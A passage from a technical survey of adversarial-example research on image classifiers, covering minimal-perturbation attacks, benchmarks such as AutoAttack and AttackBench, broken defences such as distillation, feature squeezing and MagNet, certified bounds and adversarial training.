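    clip the changed image to valid pixels
    reduce gamma and alpha
return best
```

Here `size` is the chosen norm and `length` is always the L2 norm. The `dual_size` of the gradient is its L2 norm for an L2 attack, its L1 norm for an L∞ attack and its L∞ norm for an L1 attack. Until FMN finds its first misclassified input, it sets the radius with the same linear estimate as DeepFool. For an L0 attack, the radius is the number of input values that may change, and FMN keeps only the largest changes up to that limit.

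After the first error, the radius moves back and forth across the boundary in smaller and smaller steps. In the two-pixel example, the true minimum is 0.2. Suppose FMN finds its first error at a radius of 0.30 and `gamma` falls from 0.30 to 0.05 over the next six steps.

| Radius | Label | Smallest change so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0.300 | wrong | 0.300 |
| 0.210 | wrong | 0.210 |
| 0.158 | correct | 0.210 |
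| 0.189 | correct | 0.210 |
| 0.217 | wrong | 0.210 |
| 0.196 | correct | 0.210 |
| 0.205 | wrong | 0.205 |

DDN doesn't reduce its adjustments in this way, so the length of its perturbation keeps rising and falling by the same proportion. DDN also needs a starting value for ε, and it uses cross-entropy as its loss where FMN uses the logit gap.

### Walking along the boundary

The attack in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019) starts from a picture that the model already labels differently from the original, normally the closest such picture in the dataset. The attacks described so far start from the original and look for the boundary. This one uses up to ten steps of binary search to find the boundary between the two pictures, then moves along it towards the original.

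Call the current image $x'$, its margin $m(x')$ and the gradient of that margin $b$. The attack chooses the next step $s$ by solving

$$\min_{s}\ \lVert x-x'-s\rVert_p \quad\text{such that}\quad m(x')+b^{\top}s=0,\quad \lVert s\rVert_2^2\le r,\quad x'+s\in[0,1]^n .$$

The first condition keeps the image on the boundary, to the extent that the boundary is flat. The second limits the length of the step, because the flat approximation holds only nearby. In the two-pixel example, the boundary is the line $3\delta_1+4\delta_2=1$. If the attack reaches the line at (0.333, 0), the point on the line closest to the original image is (0.12, 0.16), which is 0.267 away from the attack's position. The attack gets there in three steps of at most 0.1 each.

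Brendel and colleagues argue that gradients are most reliable near the boundary. The Carlini and Wagner attack has to cross the region around the original image, where a defence may have flattened or scrambled the gradients. Brendel and colleagues' attack is also less sensitive to its settings. Its results were less than 15% worse when the step limit was 100 times too large or too small, whereas the Carlini and Wagner attack's results were almost 50% worse when the learning rate was wrong by a factor of ten.

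Brendel and colleagues' attack solves an optimization problem at each step in addition to running the model, and query counts leave out this work. They describe the extra time as small. Pintor and colleagues found this to be true for untargeted L2 attacks on CIFAR-10, where the attack took 26.6 milliseconds per query and FMN took 24.9. The gap was larger in L∞, at 61.3 milliseconds compared with 24.8 for FMN, and in targeted L0 attacks on a small MNIST network, at 60.9 compared with 5.1.

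### Query–distortion curves

A query–distortion curve plots the median size of the changes an attack has found against the number of queries it has made. A good attack's curve drops quickly and levels off at a low value. Brendel and colleagues reported that their L2 attack came close to its final value in about 10 to 20 queries, while the Carlini and Wagner attack often needed several hundred iterations.

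Pintor and colleagues ran a similar comparison two years later, counting only forward passes as queries. The table gives the median L2 change after 1,000 queries on three of their networks and, in brackets, the number of queries each attack needed to come within 10% of that value. The FAB attack linearizes the model as DeepFool does but is designed to stay near the boundary.

| Attack | MNIST, undefended | MNIST, L∞ adversarial training | CIFAR-10, L∞ adversarial training |
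|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 1.49 (110) | 4.22 (799) | 0.67 (67) |
| DDN | 1.46 (12) | 1.71 (136) | 0.64 (13) |
| FAB | 1.45 (14) | 1.36 (60) | 0.66 (18) |
| Boundary walk | 1.43 (20) | 1.34 (24) | 0.63 (22) |
| FMN | 1.41 (16) | 1.23 (94) | 0.61 (28) |

The newer attacks were several times faster than the Carlini and Wagner attack on every network, but on the undefended network and the CIFAR-10 network they found only slightly smaller perturbations. The Carlini and Wagner attack would therefore still have given nearly the right perturbation size on those two networks.

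All of these counts understate the computation required. Pintor and colleagues ran every attack 10 to 16 times per image, with different settings or starting points, and kept the best result at each query count. Brendel and colleagues tried up to 96 settings for the Carlini and Wagner attack, with five repetitions of each. Using one setting for all images takes less computation but can give much worse results. On the adversarially trained MNIST network, FAB's median L1 change was 3.08 with settings chosen per image and 225.7 with a single setting. FMN's median rose from 2.95 to 4.18.

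### What a loose attack does to an estimate

An attack that finds changes larger than necessary shifts the robustness–perturbation curve to the right. Suppose it overestimates every distance by 50%. The five pictures from the first section, with true distances of 0, 0.4, 0.9, 1.3 and 2.0, then have measured distances of 0, 0.6, 1.35, 1.95 and 3.0, and the measured robust accuracy at a budget of 1.0 is 60% instead of 40%.

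If the error were the same for every model, rankings would survive it, but it isn't. In the table above, the Carlini and Wagner attack makes the adversarially trained MNIST network look almost three times as robust in L2 as the undefended one, with medians of 4.22 and 1.49. With FMN the medians are 1.23 and 1.41, and the advantage is gone. The training had used L∞ attacks, so an evaluator who relied on the Carlini and Wagner figures would have reported a striking case of robustness transfer from L∞ to L2 that the other attacks don't support. (All the medians are upper bounds, so FMN's figures don't prove that the trained network is the weaker of the two.)

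Brendel and colleagues had found the same problem on this network, with a median of 3.24 for the Carlini and Wagner attack and 1.15 for their own. On a defensively distilled network, the two attacks differed by only 2%. Part of the large gap may come from stopping the Carlini and Wagner attack early. Pintor and colleagues allowed it nine values of $c$ and at most 250 steps for each. That is at most 2,250 steps in total, about a ninetieth of the 200,000 in the original loss comparison. Neither team tested whether the full search would have closed the gap.

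In 2015, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues warned that imprecise attacks could lead to misleading conclusions about robustness. A year later, Carlini and Wagner's results showed that DeepFool, the attack Moosavi-Dezfooli's team had proposed, was also imprecise.

### AutoAttack

Fixed-budget attacks can also overestimate robustness. The most common, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly steps in the direction that increases the loss and moves the result back within the budget. On an undefended ImageNet network with an L∞ budget of 0.0006, Brendel and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 51% with PGD and 37% with their boundary walk.

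AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, reduces this risk by running four attacks in turn:

- APGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size, with cross-entropy as the loss;
- APGD again, with the margin divided by the gap between two other logit values, so that scaling up all the logits has no effect;
- FAB, the minimal-perturbation attack from the table above;
- Square, which changes random square patches and uses only the model's outputs, not its gradients.

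Under AutoAttack, an image counts as robust only if it survives all four attacks. The user has nothing to tune, which makes results from different laboratories comparable. RobustBench, a widely used public ranking of defended models, relies on AutoAttack.

The number of queries AutoAttack uses depends on the model, because it needs few for images that it gets misclassified early. Scionis and colleagues measured the average number of queries per image on 30 defended models. In L2, AutoAttack used 7,006 on a CIFAR-10 model with 71.1% robust accuracy and 903 on one with 7.4%, or very roughly 100 queries for each percentage point of robust accuracy. These counts cover only one perturbation budget.

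### How AttackBench scores an attack

By 2024, there were many attacks, but they were hard to compare. Each had outperformed its predecessors in its own paper, but the papers used different models and different numbers of queries. AttackBench, the benchmark by Cinà and colleagues, tests every attack under the same conditions by placing a wrapper around the model. The wrapper counts forward and backward passes, stops the attack when it reaches the limit, and keeps the smallest successful change. Many attack programs return only the last image they tried, which may not be the best one if the attack moves back and forth across the boundary.

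The benchmark scores each attack by its optimality. For each image, it takes the smallest change that any tested attack found, and from these it draws the best available robustness–perturbation curve. If $A$ is the area under one attack's curve, $A^*$ is the area under the best curve, $\rho(0)$ is the accuracy without an attack and $\varepsilon_0$ is the budget at which the best curve reaches zero, then

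$$\text{optimality}=\frac{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0-A}{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0-A^*},$$

with both areas measured from 0 to $\varepsilon_0$. A score of 1 means that the attack matched the best result on every image, and 0 means that it found nothing within $\varepsilon_0$.

Suppose the best changes for the five pictures are 0, 0.4, 0.9, 1.3 and 2.0. The area under this curve is their average, 0.92, and $\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0$ is 0.8 × 2.0 = 1.6. If another attack finds 0, 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.4, the 2.4 counts as 2.0 because the area is measured only up to 2.0, so the average is 1.0. The attack's optimality is (1.6 − 1.0)/(1.6 − 0.92) = 0.6/0.68, or 88%.

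The score depends on the other attacks in the comparison. A score of 1 means only that none of them did better, and the true minimum may be smaller.

Cinà and colleagues also found that different implementations of the same attack could give significantly different results, and they identified five programming errors, some of which stopped an attack from finishing. An evaluator who reports "robust to attack X" therefore needs to say which implementation and settings they used.

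### Ensembles with a set number of queries

AttackBench ranks attacks one at a time, but an attack that is mediocre on average may still be the best on some images. In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues used the same optimality score to choose combinations of attacks. Their pool had seven members. FMN, DDN and five others ran for up to 500 steps, or 1,000 queries, in each run:

- σ-zero, an L0 attack that replaces the count of changed values with a smooth approximation, so that gradient descent can reduce it;
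- Alma, an augmented-Lagrangian attack, which adjusts the weight on the error term during a single run instead of restarting for each value of $c$;
- PDPGD and PDGD, two primal–dual attacks that also adjust this weight as they go;
- APGDmin, a new attack that combines AutoAttack's APGD steps with a radius that shrinks and grows as in FMN.

Most of these attacks can also start from random points near the image, and all can target specific wrong labels. The researchers tried up to five random starts and the nine most probable wrong labels, counting any error as a success.

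They then had to divide a fixed number of queries among all these runs. Trying every division would take far too long, so they used a greedy rule. Starting from nothing, it repeatedly makes the one addition that raises average optimality most per extra query. An addition of 100 queries that gains 0.2 points would beat one of 500 queries that gains 0.5. They recorded the ensemble at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image, and each larger ensemble contains the smaller ones, so an evaluator can start with the cheapest and extend it later. At 12,000 queries the rule had divided them as follows, with a dash where an attack doesn't support the norm:

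| Attack | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ-zero | 8,500 | – | – | – |
| APGDmin | – | 9,000 | 2,900 | 7,500 |
| PDPGD | 3,200 | 2,700 | 0 | 3,500 |
| PDGD | – | – | 6,100 | – |
| Alma | – | 0 | 3,000 | – |
| FMN | 300 | 300 | 0 | 1,000 |
| DDN | – | – | 0 | – |

DDN, which ranked first for L2 in AttackBench, got no queries. The rule allocates queries based on what an attack adds to the others, and presumably the other L2 attacks already covered the images where DDN does well.

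Scionis and colleagues chose the ensembles on 17 defended models and tested them on 13 others, from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. To compare whole curves, they ran AutoAttack at ten budgets per model and drew straight lines between the results, so its optimality scores are approximate. The comparison at the standard budgets needs no such step. For the 12,000-query ensembles, the results on the 13 models were:

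| Norm | Whole curve: ensemble at least as good | Standard budget: ensemble at least as good | Mean robust accuracy compared with AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 13 models | 10 models | 0.6 points lower |
| L2 | 12 models | 13 models | 1.5 points lower |
| L∞ | 10 models | 5 models | 0.2 points higher |

Lower robust accuracy means a stronger attack. The ensembles' clearest advantage is in L2. On one ImageNet model, AutoAttack lowered robust accuracy to 20.3%, and the largest ensemble lowered it to 15.5%. In L∞, the norm that most of the defences were trained against, AutoAttack remains slightly better at the standard budget.

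Increasing the budget from 4,000 to 12,000 queries brought small gains, raising average optimality on the 13 models from 97.8% to 98.9% in L1, from 98.8% to 99.6% in L2, and from 99.3% to 99.6% in L∞. Whether the ensembles use fewer queries than AutoAttack depends on the model. On the CIFAR-10 model that took AutoAttack 7,006 queries, the 4,000-query ensemble found a lower robust accuracy, 70.5% compared with 71.1%. On a model with no L∞ robustness, AutoAttack brought the accuracy to zero in only 192 queries, while the smallest ensemble has a budget of 4,000. These figures exclude the computation needed to build the ensembles, which required running the whole pool on the reference models.

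Scionis and colleagues suggest screening new defences with the ensemble that uses the fewest queries. If a new defence's curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established defence's curve after 12,000, the evaluator can reject the new defence early, because more queries can only lower its curve further. They also conclude that the rejected defence is less robust at every budget, but this doesn't strictly follow, because the established defence's curve is an upper bound too, and a better attack might lower it by more.

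All seven attacks in the pool depend on gradients, whereas AutoAttack includes Square, which doesn't. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their ensembles can't faithfully evaluate defences that obscure their gradients or contain parts with no usable gradient, and they propose adding black-box attacks to the pool.

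## Does stopping the smallest change stop larger or more confident ones?

The smallest successful change moves a picture just across the decision boundary. A defence that adds noise to its input, smooths it or rounds its pixel values may therefore undo many minimal changes, even though slightly larger ones would still fool the defence.

For a linear model with two classes, this effect has an exact formula. Let $W$ be the length of the weight vector, and suppose that an attack has put the wrong class ahead by κ. The defender then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel. Each pixel's noise shifts the logit gap by the noise times that pixel's weight, and the shifts add up to a Gaussian with standard deviation σW. The original label returns if the total shift exceeds κ in the right direction, which has probability

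$$P(\text{original label returns}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\kappa}{\sigma W}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below $z$. This gives 50% at κ = 0, 16% at κ = σW and about 2% at κ = 2σW.

The two-pixel model from the earlier sections has a margin of 1 and $W=5$. With σ = 0.05, the noise changes the label of the clean picture about three times in 100,000, but it undoes the smallest adversarial change, of length 0.2, half the time. But if the attacker sets κ = 0.5, the change grows to 0.3 and the noise undoes it only about 2% of the time.

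The extra distance is κ/W, so the attacker needs to go only 2σ past the boundary, however many pixels the picture has. On an MNIST digit with 784 pixels, noise with σ = 0.05 has a typical length of 1.4, yet in a linear model an extra 0.1 in the right direction is enough to withstand it. (A deep network's boundary is curved, so the chance of recovery at κ = 0 need not be exactly half.)

### Defensive distillation

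Defensive distillation leaves the input alone and changes how the network learns. It uses a softmax with a temperature $T$, which divides the logits $z_i$ before turning them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. At $T=2$, the first section's logits of 5, 3 and 1 give probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, where the ordinary softmax gave the top class 0.867. The method has four steps:

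1. Train a first network at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Record the probabilities it gives for each training picture at that temperature.
3. Train a second network of the same design to reproduce those probabilities, again at the high temperature.
4. Use the second network at a temperature of 1.

The recorded probabilities contain more information than a label alone, for example that a certain 7 looks a little like a 1. Learning from them was meant to reduce overfitting and remove the "blind spots" where adversarial examples were thought to lie.

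Changing the temperature in the last step had a side effect. During training, the softmax divides the second network's logits by 100, so the network learns to make them about 100 times larger. At a temperature of 1, the softmax no longer shrinks them. Logits of 500, 300 and 100 give the second class a probability of about $10^{-87}$, which a computer stores as 0 because the smallest positive number in the usual 32-bit format is about $10^{-45}$. Carlini and Wagner found that the gradient usually rounded to 0 as well, so the L-BFGS attack and DeepFool had no direction to follow.

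This is an example of gradient masking, where a defence makes gradients tiny or misleading without moving the decision boundary much. The logits still had useful gradients, so even the L-BFGS attack worked again when Carlini and Wagner replaced cross-entropy with their logit loss. They suggested that dividing the logits by $T$ before the softmax would also fix the masking.

Other attacks failed for different reasons. One version of JSMA works on logits but gives equal weight to every class, including those the model is very unlikely to predict. It may reject a pixel change that raises the target's logit because the same change raises an unlikely class's logit slightly more, and the enlarged logits make this worse. The fast gradient sign method still failed after a division by $T$, and Carlini and Wagner couldn't explain why.

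Their own three attacks always succeeded, and the mean changes for random target labels were:

| Norm | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation had added almost no value. That fits the MNIST results, where the changes needed to fool the network grew by 13% to 25%. It slightly understates the effect on CIFAR-10, where the L2 and L∞ changes grew by about 80%, although the L∞ change was still only 0.023, or about six of a colour value's 255 steps.

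Raising the distillation temperature made the older attacks fail more often without making the networks more robust. In the original tests on MNIST, attack success fell from 91% at a temperature of 1 to 24% at 5 and 0.5% at 100. But when Carlini and Wagner trained networks at temperatures from 1 to 100, they found no relationship between temperature and the size of the change that their L2 attack needed (the correlation was −0.05).

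They also broke distillation without using its gradients. They ran the L2 attack on an undefended MNIST network with different values of κ and tested the resulting images on the distilled network. As a baseline, they tested transfer between two ordinary networks, each trained on half of the data. Between the ordinary networks, the share of images that transferred rose steadily from κ = 0 to κ = 20 and then stayed near 100%. On the distilled network, it reached 100% only at κ = 40.

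Distillation therefore blocked some images that would have fooled an ordinary network, but not the most confident ones. This is why Carlini and Wagner recommend testing every defence this way. The test works even if the defence hides its gradients completely.

### Feature squeezing

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, tried to exploit how fragile small changes are by simplifying each picture and comparing the network's output before and after. One of their methods, or squeezers, rounds pixel values to fewer levels. If it rounds every value in an MNIST digit to 0 or 1, a pixel that an attacker has raised from 0.1 to 0.4 still rounds to 0. Another squeezer, median smoothing, replaces each pixel with the median of a small window around it.

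The detector adds up the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, which gives a score from 0 to 2. If the simplified picture gets a very different answer, the score is high and the detector rejects the input. With several squeezers, it uses the highest score. Xu and colleagues set the threshold to reject no more than about 5% of clean pictures. The detector then caught 98% of successful adversarial examples on MNIST, 85% on CIFAR-10 and 86% on ImageNet. A shorter report, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017), gave detection accuracies of 98.8% on MNIST and 87.5% on CIFAR-10 against Carlini and Wagner's three attacks.

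These averages hide large differences between attacks. On CIFAR-10, with smoothing over windows of two by two pixels, Xu and colleagues found:

| Attack | Mean L2 change | Correct label after smoothing | Caught by the full detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, L2 | 0.29 | 87% | 100% |
| Carlini and Wagner, L∞ | 0.45 | 84% | 98% |
| Iterative gradient sign | 0.37 | 56% | 55% |
| Fast gradient sign | 0.86 | 38% | 21% |

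The detector caught every example from the Carlini and Wagner L2 attack but missed most of those from the older, much cruder fast gradient sign method. Xu and colleagues suspected that their squeezers worked best on small changes. That could explain the result for the fast gradient sign method but not for the iterative version, which made smaller changes than the Carlini and Wagner L∞ attack in both L2 and L∞ and whose examples were no more confident on average. The iterative method also accepted any wrong label, whereas the Carlini and Wagner attack aimed for a particular one. The cause remains unclear, but resistance to the stronger minimal-perturbation attack didn't guarantee resistance to the weaker fixed-budget ones.

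Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, tried the simplest possible response, which was to raise κ. The feature squeezing experiments had used κ = 10. Sharma and Chen ran the Carlini and Wagner L2 attack on the same networks at higher values, without telling it anything about the detector. For untargeted attacks on 100 images from each dataset, they found:

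| Dataset | κ | Success against the detector | Mean L2 change | Mean L∞ change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 0% | 1.96 | 0.57 |
| MNIST | 20 | 15% | 2.47 | 0.67 |
| MNIST | 30 | 64% | 3.02 | 0.75 |
| MNIST | 40 | 87% | 3.59 | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 32% | 0.27 | 0.033 |
| CIFAR-10 | 30 | 78% | 0.71 | 0.073 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 96% | 1.42 | 0.130 |
| CIFAR-10 | 70 | 100% | 2.83 | 0.243 |

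The same pattern held when the attack aimed at particular labels. On CIFAR-10, it never succeeded at κ = 10 and always succeeded at κ = 70. An attack that also penalizes the L1 norm succeeded more often at low confidence on MNIST, with 80% success at κ = 20.

The extra confidence required much larger changes, though. On CIFAR-10, the mean L2 change grew tenfold to 2.83, more than five times the usual budget of 0.5. Sharma and Chen argue that the pictures still looked like the originals, and a change of that size, spread evenly over a picture, would move each colour value by only about 13 out of 255. Their results refute any claim that the detector stops every change a person would overlook. Only the 32% success at κ = 10 counts against the narrower claim that it stops changes within small L2 budgets.

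An adaptive attacker can instead include the detector in the search. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He and colleagues, 2017) does so by adding a penalty to the Carlini and Wagner L2 attack whenever the squeezed and original pictures get different outputs. Rounding has no useful gradient, so the attack restarts several times from random points and keeps any image that succeeds. According to Xu and colleagues, He's team reported 100% success.

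Xu and colleagues then ran the attack on their own MNIST network, with a stricter threshold. It took about 20 seconds per image, roughly 60 times as long as the original attack. Untargeted attacks succeeded on 68% of images, and attacks aimed at a specified label succeeded on 44% and 24% for the two choices of label. The untargeted changes averaged 2.80 in L2, so an attacker who knew about the detector succeeded about as often as one using κ = 30, with a slightly smaller change.

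Making the rounding threshold random cut the success rate of untargeted attacks from 68% to 17%. When the attacker trained on three possible thresholds at once, the rate rose to 47%, with still larger changes.

Xu and colleagues objected that none of these success rates measured robustness, because the attacker could change the picture without limit. When they limited each pixel's change to 0.3, a common limit on MNIST, untargeted success fell to 1% and targeted success to zero. The objection is fair, but their test was probably too weak. By their description, they clipped the changes the attack had already found, which is a weaker attack than searching within the limit from the start. In the two-pixel model, clipping the L2 attack's change of (0.12, 0.16) at 0.15 gives (0.12, 0.15), which fails, although a search within the same limit would have found (0.15, 0.15), which succeeds.

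### MagNet and attacks on a copy

Meng and Chen designed *MagNet* (2017) to handle small and large changes separately. Its reformer is meant to move slightly altered pictures back towards the kind the network was trained on, while its detectors are meant to reject pictures that lie far from that kind. Both rely on autoencoders, networks that compress a picture and then rebuild it. An autoencoder trained on ordinary digits rebuilds an ordinary digit well and a strange one badly, so a large rebuilding error suggests tampering. Meng and Chen argued that MagNet would generalize to many attacks because they didn't train it on adversarial examples.

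The MagNet paper assumes that an attacker knows the classifier and that MagNet protects it, but doesn't know the parameters of the autoencoders. The defender trains several reformers and picks one at random, which makes those parameters harder to guess.

In *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) accepted those assumptions and built their own copy of MagNet. They trained 32 autoencoders and searched for a small change that fooled the classifier through all of them without triggering their detectors. They set κ = 1 to help the images transfer. They also made their detectors stricter than MagNet's, rejecting 1% of clean images instead of 0.1%, so that an image that passed theirs would usually pass the real ones.

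The images then fooled the real defence 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10. The mean L2 change rose from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10. Unlike the attack on feature squeezing at κ = 70, this one stayed within the usual CIFAR-10 budget on average. Modelling the defence helped the attacker more than raising the confidence did.

The same paper covers two other defences that the ordinary L2 attack broke when aimed at the defended model. One trained the network on noisy pictures and capped its internal signals, which raised the mean L2 change the attack needed by about 26% on MNIST and 20% on CIFAR-10. The other, APE-GAN, used a second network to clean each picture before classification. The attack fooled the cleaning network too, and the "cleaned" pictures were farther from the originals than the adversarial ones were.

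Carlini and Wagner advise anyone testing a defence against an attacker with limited knowledge to craft the adversarial images on a copy of that defence. Images crafted on an undefended model are a weaker test because they aren't designed to get past the defence.

### Ten detectors

A detector only has to flag an adversarial input, which might seem easier than classifying it correctly. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers. Three used a second neural network, three used principal component analysis (which summarizes data by its main directions of variation), two used other statistical tests, and two relied on blurring or randomness.

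The detectors were tested against three kinds of attacker, with different amounts of knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker runs the ordinary L2 attack on the undefended classifier. A perfect-knowledge attacker knows the detector and all its parameters. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the detector's type and training method, and attacks a substitute trained on separate data.

Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their makers believed, even against the zero-knowledge attacker. An attacker with perfect knowledge broke all ten. Five gave no extra robustness, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

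The detectors of Grosse and Gong show that these results can differ widely for the same defence. Grosse and colleagues added an eleventh class, "adversarial", to an MNIST classifier and trained it on attacked pictures. Gong and colleagues trained a separate detector on similar pictures. Carlini and Wagner rebuilt both and trained them on examples from the L2 attack. Grosse's detector then caught 98.5% of new examples that the attack had made against the undefended network, and Gong's caught 98%.

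When Carlini and Wagner aimed the same attack at Grosse's defended network, it succeeded every time. The mean L2 change rose only from 2.05 to 2.26, or about 10%. Gong's detector was separate, so they first had to combine it with the classifier. They treated "adversarial" as an extra class with the logit

$$(D(x)+1)\cdot\max_i Z(x)_i ,$$

where $D(x)$ is positive if the detector raises an alarm and $Z(x)_i$ are the classifier's logits. If the highest ordinary logit is 5 and $D(x)=0.2$, the extra class gets 6 and wins. If $D(x)=-0.4$, it gets 3 and loses. An image that the combined network assigns to an ordinary class has therefore passed the detector too. The unmodified attack algorithm succeeded on every image, with a mean change of 2.31.

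They chose this formula so that, as with the logit loss, a single value of $c$ would work throughout the search. Carlini and Wagner warn that the most obvious loss function often makes a detector look much more robust than it is, so even an adaptive attack can be too weak.

On CIFAR-10, where neither detector had been claimed to work, detection failed even the easier test. Catching 70% of the attacks meant rejecting 40% of clean images.

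### What a proven distance rules out

The evidence for all these defences consisted of failed attacks. A proof that no change within a given distance causes an error is much stronger evidence. Suppose someone proves that no L2 change of up to 0.5 makes a model misclassify a certain picture. An attacker limited to changes of that size then can't succeed on that picture by raising κ, copying the defence, transferring images from another model or inventing a better algorithm.

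The same reasoning shows how confidence relates to distance. Let $d(\kappa)$ be the smallest change that puts a wrong class ahead by κ. Any change that achieves this for a positive κ is also an ordinary error, so

$$d(\kappa)\ \ge\ d(0).$$

At a fixed budget, a model that is truly robust to minimal changes is also robust to confident ones. For a classifier with a detector, a proof of robustness has to cover both together and count an error only when the label is wrong and the detector doesn't flag the input. A proof about the classifier alone still rules out wrong labels, but it doesn't account for any protection from the detector.

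One way to prove a minimum distance to the nearest error is to bound how fast the margin can fall. If the margin $m$ can't change by more than $L$ per unit of L2 distance anywhere, the nearest error is at least $m/L$ away. For the two-pixel model, $L=5$ and the bound is 0.2, which is exact. A deep network's slope varies, and a limit that holds everywhere may be far steeper than the slope near most pictures, making the proven distance too small to be useful. In their 2016 paper, Carlini and Wagner described lower bounds as sound but much harder to obtain than attacks. The exact proofs described in the first section are feasible only for very small networks.

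A proof also covers nothing beyond its stated distance. In the linear model, an attacker with a budget ε larger than $d(0)$ can use the extra room to reach a confidence of

$$\kappa = W\,(\varepsilon-d(0)).$$

With a budget of 0.3, an attacker on the two-pixel model reaches κ = 0.5, which is enough to defeat the noise defence almost every time.

### Larger budgets

A model can be robust at one perturbation budget and lose most of that robustness at a slightly larger one. Xu and colleagues compared an MNIST network adversarially trained at an L∞ budget of 0.3 with an ordinary network whose inputs they rounded to black and white. The trained network did better at budgets of 0.2 and 0.3, but at 0.4 its robust accuracy was 15%, while the rounding defence still scored 88%. The 88% overstates the rounding defence's robustness because the attacker didn't know about the rounding, but this doesn't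 affect the trained network's result.

Scionis and colleagues found crossings of this kind among stronger and more recent defences. They measured each model's robust accuracy at the standard budget and also scored its whole robustness–perturbation curve. The score is the area under the model's curve as a percentage of the area under the curve of an ideal model, which matches, for each picture, the real model with the largest distance. The area under a curve is the average distance, so a model scores higher if it resists changes well beyond the standard budget.

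The table compares the two measures for five of the 20 CIFAR-10 models. The ranks are calculated from the results of the 12,000-query ensemble. Models are listed by lead researcher, and brackets show the norm used in adversarial training.

| Model | Robust accuracy at L2 = 0.5 | Rank | Whole-curve score in L2 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rade (L2) | 77.1% | 1 | 82.0 | 1 |
| Wang (L∞) | 70.3% | 5 | 59.5 | 8 |
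| Cui (L∞) | 70.1% | 6 | 58.3 | 9 |
| Jiang (L1) | 62.2% | 14 | 73.9 | 3 |
| Maini (L1, L2 and L∞) | 58.9% | 15 | 60.4 | 7 |

Jiang's model rises from 14th place to third. Its accuracy at the standard budget is eight points below Wang's, but its average distance is about a quarter larger. In the curves Scionis and colleagues plotted, Wang's model leads Maini's at 0.5 but falls behind at a larger budget, so an evaluator who tested only at 0.5 would have chosen the model that is weaker against larger changes.

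The researchers also recalculated AutoAttack's rankings at ten budgets. In L2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places. The changes were smaller in L∞ on ImageNet, where all ten models moved by at least two places. In L∞, they found only one pair of models that swapped places at budgets above the standard one, so most of the reordering in that norm probably happened at smaller budgets.

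## Can a model be trained against minimal perturbations?

Adversarial training changes the model's parameters to move the decision boundary away from the training images, whereas the defences that hid their gradients or cleaned up their inputs left it roughly where it was. Madry and colleagues gave the method its usual form in 2017, using a fixed-budget attack, and *Defense That Attacks* (2025) still trains its robust models with a variant of it. A minimal-perturbation attack instead finds where the boundary is closest to each image. That seems the natural place to push it back, so several teams have tried training on the errors these attacks find.

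### A minimization around a maximization

Write θ for the model's parameters and $\mathcal{L}_\theta$ for its loss, usually cross-entropy. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss on the pictures as they are. Adversarial training minimizes the average of the worst loss that an attacker can cause within a budget:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\ \mathcal{L}_\theta(x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

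The inner maximization is a fixed-budget attack, typically about ten steps of PGD. The outer minimization is gradient descent on θ, using the attacked pictures with their correct labels.

In the two-pixel model, the margin is 1 and the weight vector has length 5, so the worst L2 change of length 0.1 cuts the margin to 0.5. With two classes, the cross-entropy at margin $m$ is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, which gives a loss of 0.31 on the clean picture and 0.47 on the attacked one. Adversarial training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked picture.

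Every update changes the model, so the attack has to run again on each picture in each pass over the data. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, timed the Carlini and Wagner attack and their own DDN attack on 1,000 pictures from the dataset. Multiplying their figures by 50 gives the cost of one pass:

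| Attack used in training | Queries per picture, with the update | Queries per pass | Attack time per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 100,000 | – |
| PGD, 10 steps | 22 | 1.1 million | – |
| DDN, 100 steps | 202 | 10.1 million | 4 minutes |
| Carlini and Wagner, full search | 72,020 | 3.6 billion | 25 hours |

Thirty passes would take about two hours with DDN and a month with the Carlini and Wagner attack. These times are for a small network on one 2017 graphics card, and the networks used in robust training are much larger.

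Stopping the Carlini and Wagner attack early doesn't solve the problem, because the perturbations it finds are then much larger. With 25 steps for each of four values of $c$, its mean L2 perturbation on ImageNet was 1.58, compared with 0.47 for the full search and 0.38 for DDN in 100 steps. Choosing one value of $c$ in advance doesn't work either. On MNIST, the best value ranged from $2^{-11}$ to $2^5$ across images, and it was often higher for adversarially trained models, so it would shift during training.

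Fixed-budget training now takes even less compute. "Free" adversarial training, the variant in *Defense That Attacks*, computes gradients for both the parameters and the image in one backward pass. It repeats each batch several times, updating the model and the perturbation together each time.

### One budget for every picture

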